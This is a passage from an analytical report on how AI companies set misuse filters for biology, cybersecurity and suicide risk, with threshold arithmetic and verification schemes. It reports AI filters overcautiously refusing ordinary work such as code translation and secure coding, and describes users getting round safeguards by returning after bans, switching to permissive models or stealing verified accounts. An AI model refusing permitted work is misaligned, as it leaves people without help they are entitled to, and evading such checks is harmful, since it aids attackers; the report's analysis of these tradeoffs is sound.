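Three days after the model launched, the US government placed export controls on it, and Anthropic withdrew it for a few weeks. The dispute concerned cybersecurity, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*, so it was unrelated to the biology filter.

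In early August, Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

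An operator can achieve such a drop by raising the threshold or improving the classifier. Anthropic says its classifier did improve. As a rough calculation, suppose the launch version flagged 95% of elementary biology questions and the new one flags 14%, a cut of 85%. If the separation stayed at 2.1 and only the threshold changed, recall would fall from 99.99% to about 85%. To make the same cut while keeping recall at 99%, the new classifier would need a separation of 3.4.

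That much separation is plausible for elementary questions, because a question about a blood test sounds very different from one about modifying a virus. Rewriting the rules can't separate a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory when both ask the same thing. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it announced no recall figure for either version, so outsiders know how many fallbacks the change removed but not how many misses it added.

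The change also helps products whose users mostly ask elementary questions much more than products used by professionals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, describes the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in flags on benign elementary biology and medical questions. Research and development queries still go to Opus.

Two hypothetical products each have 1,000 biology fallbacks a day before the change. In this example, the change cuts fallbacks from elementary questions by 85% and doesn't reduce those from research. In a consumer chat app, 950 come from elementary questions and 50 from research, so about 190 remain, a drop of 81%. In a drug company's software, which reaches the model through the API, 200 come from elementary questions and 800 from research, so about 830 remain, a drop of only 17%. Each remaining flag may also be worse for the API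 customer, because without the optional fallback the software gets no answer.

Some consumers were also unimpressed by the loosened safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes an observer who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

### Five projects that Anthropic investigated

In September, Anthropic described five research projects in which scientists used its models in ways that could help develop biological weapons. It did not name the people, institutions or countries. The table lists what the safeguards did in each case.

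| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Changing how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity | Blocked the request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour |
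| An atlas of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Let most of the work through, by design |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | Let most of the work through, by design |

Some commentary conflated these outcomes. The subheading of Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, refers to five blocked chats, but the classifier stopped the requests only in the chikungunya case and limited the bird flu researcher to weaker models. Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases, but a ban is a different safeguard that applies only after the model has already given some help.

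Even the successful blocks had limited effects. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operators returned within days and routed sensitive requests to more permissive models. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research. The papers described the changes to the virus as removing functions. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judges that the models' help was mostly clerical, so the restriction seems to have reduced the benefit without stopping the work.

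The orthopoxvirus application got through because it proposed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene. But knowing which genes let a virus defeat the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier did what Anthropic had built it to do, which was to keep novices from making known weapons. These were experts working on new compounds, largely with medical aims.

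None of the five projects used Fable 5, so they show the limits of the narrower filter but not how well the wide one works. The wide filter would probably have flagged all five, since they involve virology, toxicology or molecular design. But it would have sent the requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application.

It isn't clear that the three projects that got through were misses. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and venom research has produced medicines, including captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from studying toxic components in snake venom. The cases were suspicious largely because of facts outside the requests: a link to a military institute, a hidden location, or an instruction to keep the names of toxins vague in progress reports. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states,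 it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic also points out that scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a filter that could detect each user's intentions would have let most of them through.

The revised filter lets through questions about symptoms and still blocks virology, so it allows some benefit and prevents some harm. The company's conclusion that, where expert work has both good and bad uses, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" is therefore too strong if taken literally. It is right for requests whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, where the operator has to choose between refusing legitimate users and helping malicious ones. Anthropic argues that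 the safest way to offer these abilities is to vet users before giving them access, and to use filters for the most dangerous content.

### What researchers object to

Biologists' first complaint is that the filter flags requests that have nothing to do with weapons. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable 5 to translate salmon from the programming language C++ into Rust. Salmon is a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data. The classifier immediately flagged the detailed instructions and offered to send them to Opus 4.8. Patro had already translated several other programs with earlier Opus models, so the fallback was not a serious problem, but it removed the reason for trying the new model.

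The request was a software task that used biological terms. If those terms triggered the classifier, better training should fix the problem, and safety doesn't justify tolerating it. A virologist's blocked question is different, because unblocking it may increase the risk. Critics who call every refusal a mistake and defenders who call every refusal caution both overlook this difference.

Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". OpenAI also acknowledges, on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page, that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

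Some costs never appear in fallback statistics. A researcher who works on genomic language models, quoted in Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, would not even try to talk to Fable. People who stop asking generate no false alarms. If enough biologists leave, an operator's rate of biology fallbacks can fall in live traffic without any improvement in the filter. (Anthropic's 85% came from its own testing, so this probably doesn't explain it.)

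### The case for caution

Biosecurity specialists answer that the threat is no longer hypothetical. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, argues that the September cases are evidence of real attempts. He finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted them, but warns against overreacting. The detections are somewhat less encouraging than they appear, because Anthropic could report only the five projects it found, and the number it missed is unknown.

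Expert opinion favours some caution, though not necessarily a filter as wide as Fable 5's. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. They mainly feared that AI would make it easier for less-skilled actors to develop one, which is the danger the narrow filter addresses. The case for the wide filter also depends on models being able to significantly help people who are already experts.

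The evidence for that claim is mixed. Anthropic reported in August that Fable 5 beat experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help. In September, it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next risk tier in its safety policy, after tests that included pairing biologists with AI experts. It still kept the restrictions on research biology. That can be consistent with its judgment, because under the cost rule an operator should act on a small probability if the harm is large enough. The operator should also be willing to reconsider as evidence comes in, but a filter that blocks nearly all research biology gives it few chances to learn which requests would have been safe.

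Anthropic has since dealt with the problem mostly by distinguishing between users rather than between requests. In November 2026, it offered the same model as Fable 5.2 for the public, with safeguards that still intervene in biology, and as Mythos 5.2 for vetted life scientists and cybersecurity professionals.

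## Cybersecurity: when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. A tester looks for a flaw, writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and tries to get from one machine to the next. A criminal takes the same steps, often with the same software. Only the tester has the owner's permission, but a filter can't detect that from the wording of a request.

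### Permission is not in the text

In most security work, attackers and defenders ask for the same things. An administrator scans a network to find a forgotten server, and an intruder scans it to find a way in. Someone who searches a program for flaws may want to repair them or to use them. Defenders even write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a patch has closed it.

Harmful and harmless requests also overlap in biology, but a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory eventually want different products. In cybersecurity, a penetration tester's job is to imitate an attacker, and the better the imitation, the less evidence the text of a request contains of which one wrote it. Anthropic writes in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and "under what authorization".

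If an operator asks users whether they have permission, an attacker can type "I have the owner's consent" as easily as a tester can. If both groups write that sentence equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't change the odds of harm.

False alarms can also cause the kind of damage the filter is supposed to prevent. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders. A defender who gets no help may leave open a flaw that an attacker could later use. If one refused defender in 1,000 leaves a flaw that leads to as much damage as one missed attacker would do, then a miss is at most 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Weapons filters have no such limit, because refusing a chemistry student doesn't help anyone make a nerve agent.

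### Four categories for Fable 5

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories and has trained Fable 5's classifiers to tell them apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the filter to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
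| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it, although some false alarms will occur |

The order reflects how much each activity helps attackers compared with defenders, and how much damage it can do. Even the top category includes some honest work. Defenders regularly practise hiding from antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits it because it is common in real attacks and can do great harm. Some activities in different categories are also very similar. Debugging malware is prohibited, while reverse engineering it (working out how the finished program operates) is benign. A researcher who repairs a captured virus so it runs in a laboratory is arguably doing both.

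The line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding depends on what other companies' models can do, so it moves as those models improve. If rival models can already find a flaw, Anthropic sees a benefit in letting Fable 5 find and fix it. If none of them can, Anthropic wants the filter to block the search. But a request to check a program for flaws may read the same whether the program contains an easy flaw, a very subtle one or none, and the user doesn't know which either. The filter would often have to judge the model's answer rather than the request.

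The cost rule supports drawing the line there, because a missed request adds only the damage the attacker couldn't have done with other tools. Oathout and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,849 misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can therefore often get some help from a weaker model.

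But misses may also have become more serious, because attackers now need less skill. In an earlier study by the research institute RAND, people with AI help did not do significantly better at hacking exercises and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the same exercises, using models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. If that carries over to real networks, a request that gets through can enable an attack by someone who previously lacked the skill, and there are more potential attackers.

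### A blocked blog post and a threshold set on purpose

Security researchers complained about Fable 5's safeguards as soon as it came out in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports both complaints.

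The filter may have reacted to code in the blog post, since the classifiers check everything the model reads and security blogs often print working exploit code. Suiche's example is harder to excuse, because secure coding is the first item on Anthropic's benign list.

Users of later models made similar complaints. Sebastian van de Meer, a German researcher who reports flaws to the owners of the affected systems, ran into the filter several times while tracing a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. Opus 5.5 showed him a notice that its safeguards could also flag work unrelated to security. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) nevertheless calls the restriction right and writes that he would have worried more without it.

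Stories like these show that the filter makes mistakes, but not how often. Anthropic's help page on billing offers an indirect clue. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model answers, because it says false-positive rates are lowest in those categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. The cyber classifier therefore has a higher false-positive rate than the other three, though the page gives no figures. Anthropic also warns people doing routine security work to "expect high fallback rates".

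Anthropic accepted many of these false alarms in exchange for stronger safeguards. A week before the launch, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* had called making cyber safeguards both strong and precise a major challenge. On 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned from its withdrawal over export controls, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

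The returning model also had a new classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, even though debugging is also on the benign list. The threshold, not the list, determines what users can actually do, so in July they could do less of what Anthropic wants to allow.

A small increase in the false-positive rate matters because so many people use AI models to write code. Suppose 300,000 of every million requests involve code, and a new classifier raises that rate on them by half a percentage point. That adds 1,500 false alarms per million requests, three times the number of refusals by Anthropic's weapons filter. Each false alarm is fairly mild because the request falls back to Opus 4.8, but a programmer may run into several in a day.

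### Testing the person before the request

If an operator can't tell from a request's text whether the sender is a security tester or an attacker, it needs other evidence. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now check who some of their users are and apply a looser filter to those who pass. This splits users into two groups before the filter scores any request, and each group has its own prevalence of harmful requests and its own best threshold. Doctors would do the same if they used a stricter HIV cut-off for blood donors than for patients at a methadone clinic.

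The check works like any other test. Its likelihood ratio is the share of attackers who pass divided by the share of honest users who pass:

odds of harm among admitted users = prior odds × (share of attackers who pass) / (share of honest users who pass)

Suppose half of security professionals pass and 1% of attackers do. The ratio is 0.01/0.5, or 1/50, so the odds of harm among admitted users fall 50-fold. Under the cost rule, the threshold can therefore rise 50-fold at the same cost ratio.

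In an invented example, a service has 100,000 honest security workers and 100 attackers, who each send one request. A miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The separation between the two groups' requests is only 1, because the groups ask for such similar things.

| Group | Honest users | Attackers | Threshold for L | Honest users blocked | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without verification | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 30,900 (31%) | 31 |
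| Verified | 50,000 | 1 | 50 | Almost none | 1 |
| Unverified | 50,000 | 99 | 0.5 | 28,600 (57%) | 12 |

With verification, the operator misses 13 attackers instead of 31 and blocks about 2,300 fewer honest users. This didn't require a better classifier, because verification added evidence that the text didn't contain, just as a biopsy adds evidence that a mammogram can't provide.

The gains are uneven, however. Verified users hardly notice the filter any more, while the chance that it blocks an unverified honest user rises from 31% to 57%. About 99% of attackers remain in the unverified group but only half of the honest users do, so the odds of harm there roughly double (0.99/0.5). This gets worse as more professionals pass verification. If 90% of them passed rather than half, the odds would rise tenfold instead of doubling, and the cost rule would have the filter block 96% of the honest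 users left in the group.

Some requests should be refused even when the user is verified. Attackers may be thousands of times more likely than defenders to ask for ransomware that encrypts a hospital's files and demands payment, well above a threshold of 50. Both companies block some requests from most verified users.

### What verified users get

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. It then set out to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

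OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how the response to a request depends on the user. In the demonstration, a user asks for an exploit for a publicly known flaw, along with documentation. For an ordinary user, the system flags the request, or the model offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group with stronger verification, builds a tool for attacking live websites, though it tries the tool only on the local test server. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into Blue and Red tiers and added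 a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users only.

OpenAI writes that broader access will require more confidence in who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. A passport check establishes only who the user is, so a genuine penetration tester could pass it and still attack a live website whose owner never hired them.

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to its Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted teams. Anthropic then merged them into one scheme with three tiers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the merger and acknowledges that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work". The terms below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic loosens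 Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Extra work it permits | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Companies' and governments' own testing teams, and testing firms | A few weeks |
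| Specialized Access | Tests of flight systems, power grids, telecoms and payments between banks | A small group of organisations with authority to test such systems | Case by case, with the US government |

Anthropic tested the tiers on Opus 5.5 with ten exercises in planning and carrying out multistage attacks, with five attempts at each. Under the public's safeguards, the filter blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the Defense Access safeguards, it blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Defense Access, the lowest tier, therefore stops most full attacks, which it isn't meant to allow. The exercises include no purely defensive work, so they don't measure how many legitimate requests the tier unblocks.

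Applicants have to prove more than their identity. Van de Meer showed a government photo ID, explained what he needed the model for, and pointed to public evidence of his work, including his blog. Anthropic also requires members to let it store their data to look for misuse, though it has made exceptions for some organisations. Monitoring should work better on verified accounts than on anonymous ones, because people who lose an account tied to their government ID can't easily open another. The chikungunya researchers' platform, by contrast, was back within days of its ban.

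### What the programmes have achieved so far

Glasswing had about 200 member organisations by June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Between April and July its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports these figures and adds that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

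A filter that treated these organisations like everyone else would have prevented a lot of useful work. But listing a vulnerability does no good until somebody fixes it. Anthropic (2026), introducing a further programme called the Cyber Mission, admits that it hasn't "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and says that finding flaws is easier than ever.

The results also cover only one side of the calculation. To check the 50-fold figure, an operator would need the share of honest users who pass and the share of attackers who pass, neither of which can be estimated from counts of members or vulnerabilities. The operator can estimate the first share from its applications, although people who expect to be rejected may never apply. The second is much harder to estimate because an attacker who passes looks like any other successful applicant until caught.

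### Stolen accounts and genuine institutions

An attacker doesn't have to pass the check if they can take over the account of someone who did. In the invented example, suppose attackers steal one verified account in 1,000, or 50 in all. The verified group now contains 51 attackers and 49,950 honest users, so the odds of harm are about 1 to 980, roughly what they were before anyone checked an ID. But the threshold is still at 50, so the filter stops almost none of the attackers. The looser filter also makes verified accounts more worth stealing than ordinary ones.

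OpenAI has tried to close this gap. Since June 2026, individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models have had to use logins that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into typing their passwords on a fake page. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing. This should stop the most common kind of account theft, but it won't stop employees from misusing their own accounts.

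Attackers who pass are probably more dangerous than the rest, which the 50-fold figure also doesn't account for. Passing takes a plausible employer, a public record and patience, which an intelligence service can supply more easily than a teenager can. If admitted attackers would do ten times as much damage on average, the threshold should rise only fivefold. Honest professionals may lose more from a false alarm than casual users do, which would justify a larger rise. Nobody has measured either effect.

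Some applicants are who they claim to be but are still a concern. A government's testing team may be protecting its own ministries while colleagues break into another country's. Whether that team counts as an attacker depends on which government is judging. Anthropic and the US government decide together who gets Anthropic's top tier of access, which settles the question in practice but may not reassure defenders in other countries. In biology, most researchers in the Soviet weapons programme would have passed any check of degrees and employers, and the scientists behind the five projects Anthropic investigated might pass one too.

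Companies can extend access through intermediaries, but this makes customers harder to check. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a scheme in June that lets security vendors build its trusted access into the products they sell. Thousands of small businesses could benefit without applying for anything, but the vendor then has to notice if a customer is suspicious.

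### Who is left outside

Anthropic's October tiers bar individual researchers from Red Team Access. These researchers can apply for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting flaws, which a beginner can't have. Many security professionals started as hobbyists who took software apart for fun, but a hobbyist today stays in the unverified group, where the filter is strictest. OpenAI's identity checks for individuals are more welcoming to beginners.

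Access also depends on location. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from only 15 countries. A hospital in a poorer country may run the same vulnerable software as one in Boston, but it is less likely to have a security team with a public record or someone with time to apply. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support in the United States and abroad. That should help organisations that can't afford the tools, but it does less for a researcher whose country OpenAI doesn't serve or whose documents it can't check.

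Critics also object to the power this gives AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, in an industry where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm that fails verification may lose customers to one that passes, even if both have equally good staff.

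OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a case for admitting many people quickly. It describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can strengthen their systems before advanced attack tools become widely available. On this view, every month that an honest defender spends waiting for approval uses up part of that period. The argument is persuasive for defenders with systems to repair, but it is weaker as a reason to admit people quickly on little evidence, because each attacker who gets in early shortens the window for everyone else.

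Another approach is to limit what the model can return to any user. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes an Anthropic scanning tool that runs on Mythos but returns only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and refuses to carry out attacks. This suits a small company that wants to fix its own software and doesn't need exploits. But a list of flaws in someone else's software is useful to an attacker, so it still matters who owns the code.

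### The same arithmetic in biology

Anthropic uses the same method for biologists. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it opened a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its cybersecurity program. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with more permissive safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI also has a special access program for life science research.

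Verification probably has to be much stricter in biology, because a miss could be far worse. In the earlier biology example, one request in a million was harmful and the separation within biology was 2.1. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the filter blocks 79% of harmless biology questions. A check that cuts the odds of harm 50-fold lowers this to about 15% for verified scientists, which many laboratories could tolerate.

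If a miss is 100 million times as bad, the same check helps far less. The filter blocks 99.9% of harmless questions from the public and still blocks about 87% of those from verified scientists. To lower that 87% to 8%, the check would have to cut the odds of harm 10,000-fold. This means that if half of all scientists passed the check, at most one attacker in 20,000 could pass it.

An ID check and a form probably could not achieve that. An operator that lets vetted biologists ask most of their questions must therefore believe that its vetting is extraordinarily good, that a miss does less harm than the higher figure implies, or that other safeguards, such as monitoring members, will catch most of the attackers who pass the vetting.

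## Suicide and self-harm: a common signal and a poorly predictable outcome

A filter for suicide and self-harm is meant to protect the user, whereas filters for weapons and hacking protect other people from the user. This changes what counts as a good response to a flag. The filter could try to detect messages that express suicidal thoughts or to predict which users will act on them, and people often confuse these two targets. A classifier can usually recognise the messages because the evidence is in the words. Psychiatrists have tried for half a century to predict who will act on such thoughts, and they still do it badly, even with far more information than a chat contains.

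### How many people tell a chatbot

At first, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for such messages, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By October 2025 the company had published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

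The table compares these estimates with the two figures for harmful biology requests that came out of Anthropic's review of contractor chats.

| What was counted | Cases per million |
|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1,500 |
| ChatGPT messages with explicit or implicit signs | 500 |
| Harmful biology exchanges, if all 62 unexplained transcripts were harmful | About 0.5 |
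| Harmful biology exchanges, upper limit if none was | About 0.02 |

Suicidal messages are therefore at least a thousand times as common as weapons requests seem to be, although contractors don't represent the public well. The higher prevalence makes high precision much easier to achieve. In a million messages, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 450 suicidal messages and 1,000 others, for a precision of 31%. At a prevalence of one in a million, the same detector's precision would be 0.09%.

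OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low numbers. The formula for the share of messages flagged, turned round, shows how large. If a detector flags a share q of all messages,

prevalence = (q − f) / (r − f)

where r is recall and f the false-positive rate. Suppose the detector flags 500 messages per million and has a recall of 80%. If 100 per million harmless messages trigger it, the true prevalence is about 500 per million. If 400 do, it is only about 125. OpenAI gives no error rates for its detector, though it acknowledges in a footnote that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives.

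By September 2026 ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users. If the 0.15% figure was right and still held, about 1.5 million people a week were telling it explicitly about suicidal plans or intent.

### Predicting who will act

Very few of those people die by suicide that week. In the general population, about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, or 2 per million each week. Even if ChatGPT's users died at the same rate and everyone who died had told it beforehand, only about 1 in 780 users with explicit signs would die that week.

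Suicide is hard to predict even from medical records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a systematic review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 prediction models from 17 studies that followed more than 14 million participants over time. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or higher, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

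Machine learning has improved prediction less than its developers hoped. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed patients over time, the algorithms caught 45% of suicides at a false-positive rate of 5%, a separation of about 1.5, compared with 1.8 in the National Research Council's generous polygraph example. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, recall was 46% at the same false-positive rate. Studies that compared known cases with selected controls reported 82%, but that design is prone to the spectrum effect. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

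A flag from one of these algorithms multiplies the odds by roughly ten. How much that helps depends on whom it screens.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision at a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

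The last row covers a full year, which is a long time for someone deciding whether to intervene today, so it is less usable than it looks. Shorter windows have lower base rates and therefore lower precision. About 6.5% of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks.

Precision also depends on which outcome the researchers count. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes a model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 for suicide deaths. Among mental health patients flagged for having the highest 5% of scores, 5.4% (about 1 in 19) attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% (about 1 in 385) died by suicide.

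Experts have only limited ability to predict which flagged people will attempt suicide. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' own judgement had an area under the curve of 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 within six months, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A human reviewer can confirm that a message expresses suicidal thoughts and can rule out a novelist's draft, but there is no definitive test for whether the writer will act.

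Researchers disagree about whether such weak predictions are worth using. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the predictions are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and want hospitals to assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves. Other critics have argued that the tools have no clinical value because their recall and precision are low. *Suicide prediction models* (2019) examines that argument and finds existing tools "suboptimal".

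However, Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective with a recall of only 17%, given a false-positive rate of 5%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, needed a recall of 36%. They object that at such thresholds most people who go on to harm themselves get nothing. That is a good reason not to withhold care from people the algorithm doesn't flag, but it isn't a reason against offering flagged patients something cheap.

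### Why a refusal is often the wrong response

The cost rule has so far assumed that stopping a true case does some good. Written out for any response to a possible crisis, it becomes:

respond when p × (good done to someone in danger) > (1 − p) × (harm done to someone who isn't)

Here p is the probability that the user is in danger. If someone discloses suicidal thoughts and the chatbot refuses to continue, the first quantity may be zero or negative, because the refusal turns away the person it was supposed to protect. No threshold can then justify refusing, even if the classifier is certain. A false alarm also tends to affect someone vulnerable, such as a depressed user who wanted to talk about a bad week.

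Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told an AI chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A refusal could have ended the only conversation in which she disclosed them. But if a chatbot only keeps talking, however kindly, everyone who could help in person remains unaware.

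Refusing makes more sense when the user asks for a method, because the answer itself could cause harm. The operator can refuse without ending the conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold instructions for suicide or self-harm but still respond to the person and offer local crisis resources.

### A different threshold for each response

OpenAI also uses several milder responses. ChatGPT can suggest a helpline, a doctor or a trusted adult. In September 2025 the company began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Anthropic's fallback for biology, by contrast, sends flagged users to a weaker model.

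Parents who have linked their account to their child's can also receive alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative to be alerted. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and the contact receives a short message that includes none of the conversation.

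Each response harms a wrongly flagged user to a different degree, so each needs its own threshold. The ratios below are invented.

| Response | What a false alarm does | False alarms worth accepting per correct use | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | Adds an unneeded line to an answer | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Switch to a more careful model | Makes the answer slower | 200 | 0.5% |
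| Alert a parent or friend | Reveals something private | 10 | 9% |
| Send emergency services | Brings strangers to the user's door | 2 | 33% |

A rough estimate of p shows how these thresholds would work. At the general population's rate, about 290 people per million need hospital treatment for self-harm in any week. Suppose 30% of them, or about 87, showed explicit signs in their ChatGPT conversations that week. They would be about 6% of the 1,500 users per million who show such signs. A probability of 6% is high enough to justify showing a helpline and changing the model, but too low for an alert or a call to emergency services. An operator would need stronger evidence for those, such as a stated time or a plan.

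An alert can also do more harm than good for someone in real danger. A teenager with a violent father may be worse off if the father learns about the conversation. This is a reason to let teenagers choose who is contacted, as adults can, and to consider what they have said about home before alerting a parent.

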